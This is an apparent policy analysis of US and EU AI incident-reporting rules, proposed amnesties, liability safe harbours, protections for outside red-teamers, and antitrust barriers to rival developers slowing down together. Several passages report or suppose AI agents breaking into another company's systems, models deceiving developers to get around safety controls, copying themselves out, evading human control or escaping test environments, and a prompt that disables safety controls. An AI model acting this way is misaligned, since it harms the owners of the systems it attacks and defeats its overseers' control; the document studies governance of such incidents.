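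American law imposes no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to tell the public, according to a Reuters explainer published by CNA in September 2026. This changes if there is a data breach, harm to consumers or a significant effect on investors. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can also act if a company misleads customers about the safety of its models.

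California goes further with SB 53, which requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's safety controls. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer in a similar position might have to report it only if its agents had deceived the developer.

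New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted reporting rules, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In Europe, companies that signed the AI Act's Code of Practice have between two and fifteen days to send a first report, depending on the harm. They have five days for a serious security breach, which can include a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

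The state laws penalise companies for failing to report, but they do not waive penalties for the conduct that a company reports. A prompt report might even give the state its first evidence that the company had broken its own safety framework.

### SAFE, an industry exchange without legal protection

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, wants companies to share their mishaps without waiting for a law. Its proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect confidential reports, look for recurring failures and recommend repairs. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) published the first draft for comment on 4 August. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face were among the contributors.

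Members would have to report an AI agent that entered someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no authorisation. They would also have to report some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft as saying that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A developer could explain that its model had mistaken a real company for a simulated one, but it would still have to report the attack.

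A member would make an initial report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and report on its repairs within 90. It would also have to preserve the agent's prompts, permissions and records of its actions. These records would help both investigators and anyone suing the company work out what went wrong.

SAFE offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose. Axios reports that the alliance is relying on cybersecurity's existing habit of sharing information, and Julien Soriano, an Nvidia vice-president, told the outlet that there had been "very little pushback". But supporting a draft is easy before a company has an embarrassing incident to report, so its willingness to disclose will be tested only when it has one.

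The Linux Foundation and Nvidia cite the aviation system as a model, but SAFE copies only part of it. NASA can promise confidentiality to people who file reports, and the FAA promises to waive the penalty. An industry group can promise confidentiality but has no power to waive penalties. Another Nvidia executive, Justin Boitano, compared the software that records an agent's actions to an aircraft's flight recorder. Flight recorders are used in accident investigation, a separate process in which pilots get no such waiver. SAFE would ask companies for the detailed evidence that accident investigators collect, without offering the penalty waiver that encourages pilots to come forward.

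### The bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner's bill for a voluntary federal reporting system also follows the aviation model, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal research and standards agency, collect reports of suspected and confirmed incidents from companies, public bodies, campaign groups and academics. Incidents would include any event that materially increases a danger to life, health, property or the environment.

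After consulting the developer involved, NIST would remove the names of those affected and publish selected incidents in a database. The original reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and a company would not lose trade-secret protection or attorney-client privilege by sharing a document. But the bill does not waive penalties or stop other agencies from using what a company reports. Removing names might also offer little anonymity, because a detailed description of an incident at a frontier developer could fit only a handful of companies.

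NIST is a sensible choice to receive reports because, like NASA, it has little power to punish the people who make them. But Warner's bill would not restrain the Federal Trade Commission or a state prosecutor who obtained the same information. Warner also looks unlikely to pass the bill alone. When he asked the Senate in late September to pass a different AI safety bill by unanimous consent, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

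The strongest legal protection appears in the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require designated developers to tell the Commerce Department when a model tries to evade human control, when someone steals its weights (the numbers that make the model work), or when it shows certain dangerous abilities. They would also have to report near misses in which something other than their own safeguards prevented harm, such as a model finding a way to attack a power station and failing only because the station was offline. A developer that failed to report could face fines of up to $2 million a day.

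In return, nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in a lawsuit, criminal trial or agency proceeding. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or take action against it, except to deal with a danger or enforce the reporting duty. These protections resemble those in a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

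The protection covers the report and material created solely to prepare it, but not the incident. If a victim can prove the same facts from the developer's ordinary records, the developer is still liable. Moran's bill also does not expressly protect the employees or executives who took part, a protection the cartel policy treats as essential. A manager who feared prosecution might therefore try to keep an incident out of the company's report.

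| | Position in early December 2026 | Deadline for the first report | Protection for a company that reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No waiver of penalties |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | 72 hours | No waiver of penalties |
| SAFE | Draft, for members only | Four business days | Confidentiality |
| Warner's bill | Not passed | None, because it is voluntary | Confidentiality and existing legal privileges |
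| Moran's bill | Not passed | Seven days, or sooner if harm is imminent | Limits on using the report against the developer |

No one seems to have explicitly proposed an AI amnesty. Congress is more interested in compulsory reporting. Lori Trahan wants to widen the FRONTIER Act's duty to report safety incidents, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for mandatory reporting. Companies would still need leniency under a duty to report, because one that had hidden an incident for a year would have to admit both the incident and breaking the reporting law.

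### When a company's warnings become evidence

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or releasing new AI models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They say the companies are violating California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The nonprofits also say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers.

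Much of the case against the defendants comes from their own statements. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things will go very badly, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity. The complaint also quotes an amended share prospectus, filed by Anthropic two days before the suit, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

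Anthropic had little choice about including the last of these warnings, since investors could have sued it for leaving out a serious risk. But the warning gave the nonprofits material for a different lawsuit. The companies face a similar problem when they publicly support slowing down, since the four consumers who sued in September treated such statements as evidence of an illegal pact.

The case has so far brought the companies little more than legal fees and bad publicity, and the court may reject it. An executive who warns that AI could kill everyone also has not admitted to breaking any rule, and the companies can argue that such warnings show how seriously they take safety. But their lawyers now have a reason to ask executives to say less, and the lawyers would be even more cautious about an internal report on a model that had escaped.

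A federal amnesty for AI would not stop lawsuits like this one unless Congress wrote it to bind states and private parties. States have also sued. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want financial penalties from OpenAI and limits on its development of self-improving models.

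American law already limits the use of some evidence in court so that people aren't discouraged from making things safer. If a shop mends a broken step after a customer trips on it, courts generally don't let the customer use the repair to prove negligence, since otherwise shops might leave their steps broken. Federal law similarly keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Moran's bill would extend this principle to AI incidents. It would not protect public warnings such as Amodei's, but those are less useful to a regulator than a prompt and exact account of what a model did.

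### Does amnesty reward recklessness?

A company that expects forgiveness may take more risks. The economists Massimo Motta and Michele Polo showed in 2003 that leniency can encourage collusion by reducing the penalty that cartel members expect to pay. They still found leniency useful when an authority had too few resources to catch cartels by itself.

The illustration shows the same trade-off. With a 50% chance of discovery and no amnesty, an incident costs the developer 50 on average, so it would pay up to 50 for a precaution that was certain to prevent one. With an amnesty, it can confess and pay 30, so it would no longer buy a precaution that cost 40. The amnesty brings the incident to light but makes it more likely to happen. Amnesty and protected insiders together still deter more than the original position, in which an incident cost only 20.

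A partial amnesty could recover most of what is lost. If the government kept a penalty of 15, disclosure would cost 45, still less than the 50 for hiding. The developer would confess and would also have reason to buy the precaution. But an authority does not know the true chance of discovery. If it is 40%, a penalty of 15 would keep the developer silent.

Conditions can also exclude the worst offenders. Aviation's five-year rule stops people from relying on repeated confessions, and the US cartel policy excludes a clear ringleader. A similar rule for AI could refuse amnesty to a developer that had ignored the same warning before. Southwest's case suggests someone should also inspect the repair before the waiver becomes final.

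The aviation model covers only inadvertent violations, so it would not protect a developer that deliberately skipped a safety test to release its product before a rival. Cartel leniency covers deliberate crimes, which makes it closer to what an AI amnesty would need if it aimed to expose the misconduct that a race encourages.

### Does amnesty wrong the victims?

Someone harmed by an AI system may reasonably object if the company responsible escapes punishment by disclosing what happened. Cartel leniency partly addresses this objection because victims can still sue for their actual losses. In the illustration, victims receive 30 if the developer discloses, but only 15 on average if it hides an incident that has a 50% chance of discovery. Without disclosure, many victims would not know whom to sue. Hugging Face did not know until OpenAI came forward.

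This answer fails if lawmakers also cancel private claims to make disclosure more attractive. Victims would then lose compensation for the sake of a policy that mainly benefits other people. Limiting punitive damages would be fairer, and the government could compensate victims itself if it wanted to reduce the developer's costs further. Moran's bill is harder on victims than it first appears, because they could not use the report in court even when the developer held the only other evidence. Victims would need access to the developer's ordinary records for this to be fair.

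Money also won't satisfy victims who want the guilty to face trial, and no payment would be adequate after a disaster that killed many people. Aviation avoids the hardest cases by excluding accidents from its waiver, so most reports concern mistakes that hurt nobody. The moral case for an AI amnesty is likewise strongest when a developer reveals a failure early enough for its rivals to prevent the first deaths.

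## Can a liability safe harbour reward careful developers?

Unlike an amnesty, a liability safe harbour rewards developers for what they do before anything goes wrong, which can make careful work cheaper relative to hasty work. California considered a strong version for AI in 2025, but the law it enacted in September 2026 gives developers little protection they did not already have.

### How a shield changes the price of care

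People injured by a product often sue for negligence, and must prove that its maker failed to take reasonable care. This should protect careful developers, but nobody knows what a court would consider reasonable care for a frontier model, so a developer that tests for months may still expect to lose. A safe harbour replaces some of that doubt with a stated standard. Developers that meet it may get a complete defence, a presumption of care that the victim has to disprove, or a cap on damages.

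Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing harm worth 300 units. The developer would have to pay for only 100 of that, because many victims could not trace their losses to the model. Thorough testing costs 6 units and halves the chance of harm. The tests would prevent 15 units of harm on average but save the developer only 5, less than the tests cost. If the developer expects courts to ignore its efforts, it will skip the tests.

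| What the developer does | Average cost to the developer | Average loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the tests, no shield | 10 | 20 |
| Tests, no shield | 11 | 10 |
| Tests, complete defence | 6 | 15 |
| Tests, presumption that defeats half of claims | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| Tests, damages capped at 40 | 8 | 13 |
| Buys a weak certificate, complete defence | 1 | 28.5 |

Any of the three shields makes testing cheaper for the developer than skipping it, and victims bear less than they would if the developer didn't test. The last row assumes a certifier that asks only for paperwork, which costs 1 and lowers the chance of harm to 9.5%. The developer would choose this certificate over real tests, and victims would be worse off than with no safe harbour.

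Whether a safe harbour rewards careful developers depends on who writes the standard and who checks compliance. Legislators can list acceptable standards in a statute, as Ohio did for cybersecurity, or leave the job to a regulator, as Congress did for nuclear power. They can also use private certifiers, who may know more about AI but depend on fees from the companies they certify.

### What happened to California's shield

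The first draft of SB 813 would have let California's attorney general appoint private organisations to certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a certificate in force at the time of an injury would have been a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. In the committee's example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the developer liable.

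In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to a weaker version. Courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, but victims could overcome it with evidence, and companies that merely used the model would get no protection. Plural Policy's record shows that the bill stalled in committee that May.

When the bill moved again in January 2026, it no longer included the presumption. The trade group TechNet, which had opposed the bill even with a shield, now complained that it "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). By July, the bill proposed a state commission to write a minimum standard and a more demanding "advanced" one, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Lawmakers removed the commission and both standards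 before passing the bill.

All that remains of the shield in the enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is one sentence about the value of an audit in a lawsuit. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, an audit performed under a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court can consider the audit and still find the developer negligent. Under the law, failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make anyone liable.

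Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it calls the exact meaning of the phrase unclear. The benefit may be smaller still, because companies can already argue that they fulfilled their duty by following a good standard, as the Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group that opposed the original shield, pointed out in 2025. The sentence also refers to any audit that took place, whether or not the developer passed, so a victim's lawyer could use a critical audit against the company. A sentence this vague may not cut the tested developer's expected liability by more than a fifth, the reduction needed to make testing worthwhile in the illustration.

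SB 813 tells California's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, but it does not require any developer to be audited. A companion law, AB 1405, covers the wider profession. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may check whether a company's controls on its AI meet state law. They may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would impair their objectivity. They must report any deficiencies and how to fix them, and keep their reports for ten years. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September and nine days later ordered the agency to open the register in 2027.

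Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared they would add to a patchwork of rules. A register does not make careful development more profitable, but it could help a future safe harbour, which would need auditors whom courts could trust.

### The RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would protect developers from civil claims over errors that their AI makes while professionals such as doctors and lawyers are using it to serve clients. In return, a developer would have to publish the model's design specification and a summary of its tests and limits, tell professionals about known failures, and update its documents within 30 days of finding a new failure. The protection would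 not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

If AI software missed a tumour on a scan, the patient could sue the doctor but not a developer that met these conditions. The bill rewards developers for being honest about a model's faults, whether or not they fix them, and leaves more of the risk with professionals who can't inspect the model. It would not apply to an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, where no professional was serving a client. The bill doesn't seem to have left committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress acts.

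### Ohio's cybersecurity defence

Ohio has offered companies a defence against claims over stolen data since November 2018. A company qualifies if it maintains a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The programme can be simpler for a small company or one with less sensitive data. If hackers then steal customers' personal information, the company has a complete defence to claims that its negligence caused the breach, though customers can still sue over a broken contract. No official checks the programme beforehand, so the company has to prove in court that it complied.

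Several states, including Utah, have passed similar laws, but the Ohio defence has had little visible use. There seems to be no published ruling in which a company used it to defeat a claim. Many data-breach lawsuits settle or fail for other reasons, and a company that relies on the defence has to show its opponents its security records. Ohio keeps no list of companies that qualify, so nobody knows how many improved their security to get the protection. No study seems to have shown that qualifying companies suffered fewer breaches. The law may still have persuaded some companies to adopt a security framework, but its record after eight years gives little reason to expect much from a similar defence for AI.

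### The cap on nuclear liability

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the American nuclear industry can owe after an accident. Manufacturers had been reluctant to build reactors without a limit, and private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. Today a plant needs a federal licence, and a large one must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the industry must contribute up to about $166 million for each large reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider further help for victims.

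The Act's most serious test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers began paying evacuated families' expenses within days and eventually spent about $71 million. The plant's own insurance was enough, and the shared pool has never had to pay. The accident showed that a liability cap need not prevent quick compensation, but much worse accidents are possible. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded ¥10 trillion, several times the size of the American pool.

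American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the decades after Three Mile Island, probably mostly because of stricter regulation and an institute that the industry founded in 1979 to inspect its own plants. The liability cap protects every licensed operator, so it gives a careful plant no advantage over one that barely keeps its licence. But because operators share the bill, each has a reason to worry about the others' safety. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial stake in its rivals' precautions.

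### Protection for outside testers

Independent researchers can find faults that a developer and its auditors have missed, but their work often looks like misuse. To test whether a chatbot will help build a weapon, a researcher has to try to make it do so. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading developers' terms of service prohibited much of this testing. It reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work.

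Longpre and colleagues asked companies not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, such as keeping a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance, or an open appeals process could restore suspended accounts. The company should not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies on security research.

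OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic safety research after reading a draft of the safe harbour proposal, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter of support. But *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that several companies would not change their policies until the government forced them to. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

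In January 2026 HackerOne, a platform through which companies reward outsiders for finding security flaws, introduced a standard set of promises. Companies that adopt it agree not to sue good-faith AI researchers, to exempt them from some terms of service and to support them if someone else sues, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. It is unclear how many AI developers have adopted it. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside security research. OpenAI, for example, selects the members of its own testing network and assigns their work.

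A company's promise not to sue binds only that company. Suppose a researcher tests a bank's chatbot, which runs on a frontier model, and the chatbot reveals a customer's address. The model's developer may have promised not to sue, but the bank and the customer have not. HackerOne's framework covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, partly solves this by withholding the substance of a researcher's report from an affected third party until that party agrees not to take legal action, though it cannot make anyone agree.

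A company can't prevent a prosecution either. Longpre and colleagues warn that generating some kinds of content is a crime in certain places, even for research, and that some violations of computer-fraud and copyright law are criminal too. A company that declares testing "authorised" may weaken a charge of unauthorised access to its own systems, but prosecutors decide whether to bring it. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy against charging good-faith security researchers, but it does not bind state prosecutors, and a later administration could withdraw it. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

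Klyman and his co-authors also supported an exemption for AI safety research from the federal ban on bypassing digital locks. A section of the Justice Department and Senator Mark Warner endorsed the idea. But the Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, reasoning that the main obstacles to this research came from AI companies' control of their platforms, not from the ban. Reliable protection from prosecution would probably need a statute.

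### Minimum effort and friendly certifiers

A developer with a certificate has less reason to look for dangers that the standard leaves out. In its analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "check-the-box" approach to safety. It added that companies using a certified model might avoid examining it, so that nobody could prove they had caused harm intentionally. When Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a cybersecurity liability shield in 2024, he similarly argued that it would encourage companies to do the minimum.

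The illustration supports this objection when the standard is weak. If thorough tests cost 4 instead of 6, the developer would run them without any shield, because its total cost would be 9 with the tests and 10 without them. If a weak certificate costing 1 were enough to earn the shield, the developer would stop running them. A presumption of care is harder to exploit than a complete defence, because victims can still show that the company ignored a known danger. The standard also has to keep up with the technology. Ohio gives companies a year to adapt when a framework changes, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time.

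Certifiers have reason to be lenient, because strict ones may lose customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to assess their products, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. SB 813 lets developers pay their auditors, though the payment cannot depend on the result. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, estimated in 2025 that only a handful of bodies had the expertise to become certifiers, and counted itself among them. With so few certifiers, there would be less need to compete by being lenient, but each would have great influence over what counted as safe.

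Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, and they can also send engineers to the meetings where officials develop the rules. SB 813 requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, but also AI safety experts. The bill's history doesn't suggest that large companies simply controlled it, because large trade groups opposed it even when it offered immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce objected, among other things, that the bill kept industry out of the certifying bodies. Ohio asks less of small companies, but that approach would not suit frontier AI, where a small developer's model could be as dangerous as a large one's. Public money for audits would be a safer way to help small developers.

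### Who pays the victims?

In the illustration, a complete defence with a good standard reduces the average loss left with victims from 20 to 15, because it prevents half of the harm. But anyone who is still injured by a certified model gets nothing. A fairer safe harbour would protect developers only from punitive damages, as Connecticut's cybersecurity law has done since 2021, so that victims could still recover their actual losses. The reward for care would be smaller, but it could still matter to a developer that feared a very large verdict.

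Neither type of shield has much effect on the largest disasters. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so bankruptcy already limits what victims can recover. For harm on that scale, compulsory insurance or a shared compensation fund would do more for victims than preserving their right to sue a company with no money left.

### Does a shield help a developer that stops?

These shields reward a developer for continuing carefully, which can make stopping less attractive. Suppose the model in the illustration would earn 12. Without a shield, a developer that held it back would give up the profit of 2 from releasing it untested. With a complete defence, it would give up the profit of 6 from testing and releasing it. If the model would earn only 8, the expected cost of lawsuits would keep it off the market without a shield. The defence would make it profitable to test and release the model,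 which would then have a 5% chance of causing harm.

A developer that leaves the race also remains responsible for models its customers already use. Early drafts of SB 813 could have made this worse, because they protected a developer only if its certificate was in force when the injury happened. A developer that stopped renewing its certificates after leaving could have lost its protection while its rivals kept theirs.

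Other fields are more generous to those who leave. Some insurers give retiring doctors free cover for later claims about past patients. Regulators usually let the owner of a nuclear plant carry less insurance and leave the shared pool once the plant has closed for good and its fuel has cooled enough. An AI law could similarly let a developer that stops building new models keep its liability shield, provided it continues to repair dangerous faults in its old ones.

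Even then, the liability shield would not replace the revenue a developer lost by stopping, or protect the developer from claims by customers whose contracts it broke. It also would not protect developers from an antitrust suit if they agreed to stop together.

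## Can rival developers slow down together under competition law?

Rival AI developers in the United States can probably share warnings and test each other's models without breaking competition law, but an agreement to slow down could expose them to serious lawsuits. A bill before Congress would permit such an agreement, but it had not passed by early December 2026, and the officials who enforce competition law doubt that the companies need an exemption.

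### Why a joint slowdown resembles a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They usually condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output "per se", meaning without asking what harm they did. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

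Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models until the summer. Customers would keep paying for the old models, and neither company would have to worry about losing them to a better model from the other. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that such a contract could be automatically illegal, because it would limit research, development and supply. A company that pauses on its own runs little risk under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which applies only to agreements.

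Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The joint research promise is much easier to defend, but it doesn't stop the companies from racing.

### Does safety count as a defence?

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. The Court held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition was dangerous. It added that an exception for every product that might hurt someone would amount to repealing the Sherman Act, since cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all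 be deadly if badly made.

AI developers who said they had to stop competing because competition was making them careless would be making almost the same argument. A good motive would not help them much either. In 1990 the Court condemned a boycott for higher fees by lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, even though better pay might have improved their clients' defence.

European law also treats technical development as something companies must compete on. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The companies could clean the exhaust better than the law required, but they had agreed not to compete on doing so. Daimler paid nothing because it had exposed the cartel. It was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, without price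 fixing or customer sharing.

The carmakers' agreement held back technology that protected the public, whereas an AI slowdown would hold back technology that might endanger it. European law can take account of that difference because it exempts an agreement that brings technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, as long as the restriction is indispensable and some competition remains. Developers would have to prove that they met all these conditions. To show that a pause was indispensable, they would have to show that each company could not have taken enough care alone.

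Even companies that agree to do more than the law requires may be investigated. In 2019 the US Justice Department examined whether Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen had broken competition law by agreeing with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government planned. It closed the case a few months later without taking action.

### The argument from ancillary restraints

A restriction that would be illegal by itself can be lawful if it is a reasonably necessary part of a legitimate joint project. Lawyers call such a restriction an ancillary restraint. When a baker sells her shop, for example, she can usually promise not to open another one across the street for two years, because otherwise nobody would pay much for the business.

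Two developers might use this argument if they found that both their models could escape from the same kind of test environment. They could set up a joint team to repair it and agree not to train the affected models until the team had finished. Felstead points to federal guidelines from 2000 that supported judging such restrictions under the rule of reason, though the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. He also notes that courts may decline to condemn an arrangement automatically when they have little experience of it, and no court seems to have ruled on an AI pause.

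A court would probably ask why the joint work required a pause, since companies can study safety together while each keeps training new models. The need for a pause is fairly clear when they are repairing a shared weakness, but Amodei wants a slowdown mainly to gain time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The pause is then the purpose of the agreement rather than a side condition, so the argument that it is ancillary is weak.

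Developers could also lose under the more lenient test, the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied that test to American college football because a league needs agreed rules to exist, but still struck down the league's limits on televised games. Under the *Professional Engineers* decision, a court weighs effects on competition, not lives saved. Developers would therefore have to present safety as a commercial benefit, for example by showing that hospitals and banks would buy more AI if they trusted it.

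### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter, at companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, could not commit their employers to a pause, but asking the government for help was legally safe. The Supreme Court has held since a 1961 case, about railways that campaigned against lorry companies, that the Sherman Act does not forbid rivals to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The companies could therefore jointly ask Congress for a compulsory slowdown.

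Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps. As Holland & Knight explains, developers would first admit embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks. A developer can do this without a rival's agreement. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. For instance, if a model could break into computer systems at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass agreed safety checks before taking it further. Companies might also limit their computing power for training, the kinds of training run, or their use of AI to improve AI. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's.

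The second step needs legal protection. Amodei wrote that the government might have to help through mediation or "waivers of antitrust restrictions". The scope of the waiver he wanted is less clear. The Indian Express quotes him as seeking a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes a waiver that would let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development. A waiver that covered only discussion would be of little use, because developers would also need permission to agree on limits.

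Amodei regards regulation as the most effective way to slow the industry because it also covers unwilling companies, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. In a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he explains that his second essay, in November, asked for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. This approach would avoid the antitrust problem because companies that slow down to obey a law are not making an agreement with each other.

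### Who wants a waiver?

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind quickly endorsed pacing. Altman said it had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. But OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company was already working on safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver for those talks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

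Smaller developers had more reason to worry about an antitrust waiver. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules for such an important technology. PYMNTS reports that some lawmakers also feared a waiver would strengthen the largest companies.

Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. President Trump had already called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

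The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who runs its Antitrust Division, thought that existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety, but offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a specific concern, according to Mondaq. The department was also considering new guidance. Two officials from the Biden administration shared Ferguson's scepticism about an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said that existing laws already dealt with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, argued that companies can make safe products without coordinating and that the law doesn't forbid legitimate work on security.

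Kanter is probably right about joint testing and warnings, but his argument doesn't address the case for developers agreeing on a pace. In the race models, a developer may want to slow down but refuse to do it alone, and telling each company that it is free to be careful doesn't solve that problem.

A slowdown could protect large companies from competition, depending on its terms. Smaller rivals could catch up if only the three leaders slowed down. But if the leaders wrote expensive tests and persuaded the government to impose them on everyone, a small developer might be unable to afford them. An exemption from competition law is easier to defend in the first case, though that slowdown would do less for safety if the companies that caught up were careless.

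### What each legal route permits

Companies that want advance reassurance can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A favourable letter would make a federal case unlikely, but it would not bind state attorneys general or customers, and the department could change its mind. The department might reasonably approve a short, well-defined pause to repair a shared weakness, but a general agreement to develop AI more slowly would be much harder to approve.

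In a 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could normally exchange technical details, such as a malware signature and how to block the malware. In 2015 Congress added an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. By analogy, an AI developer could warn its rivals about a prompt that disables safety controls. According to Mondaq, the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

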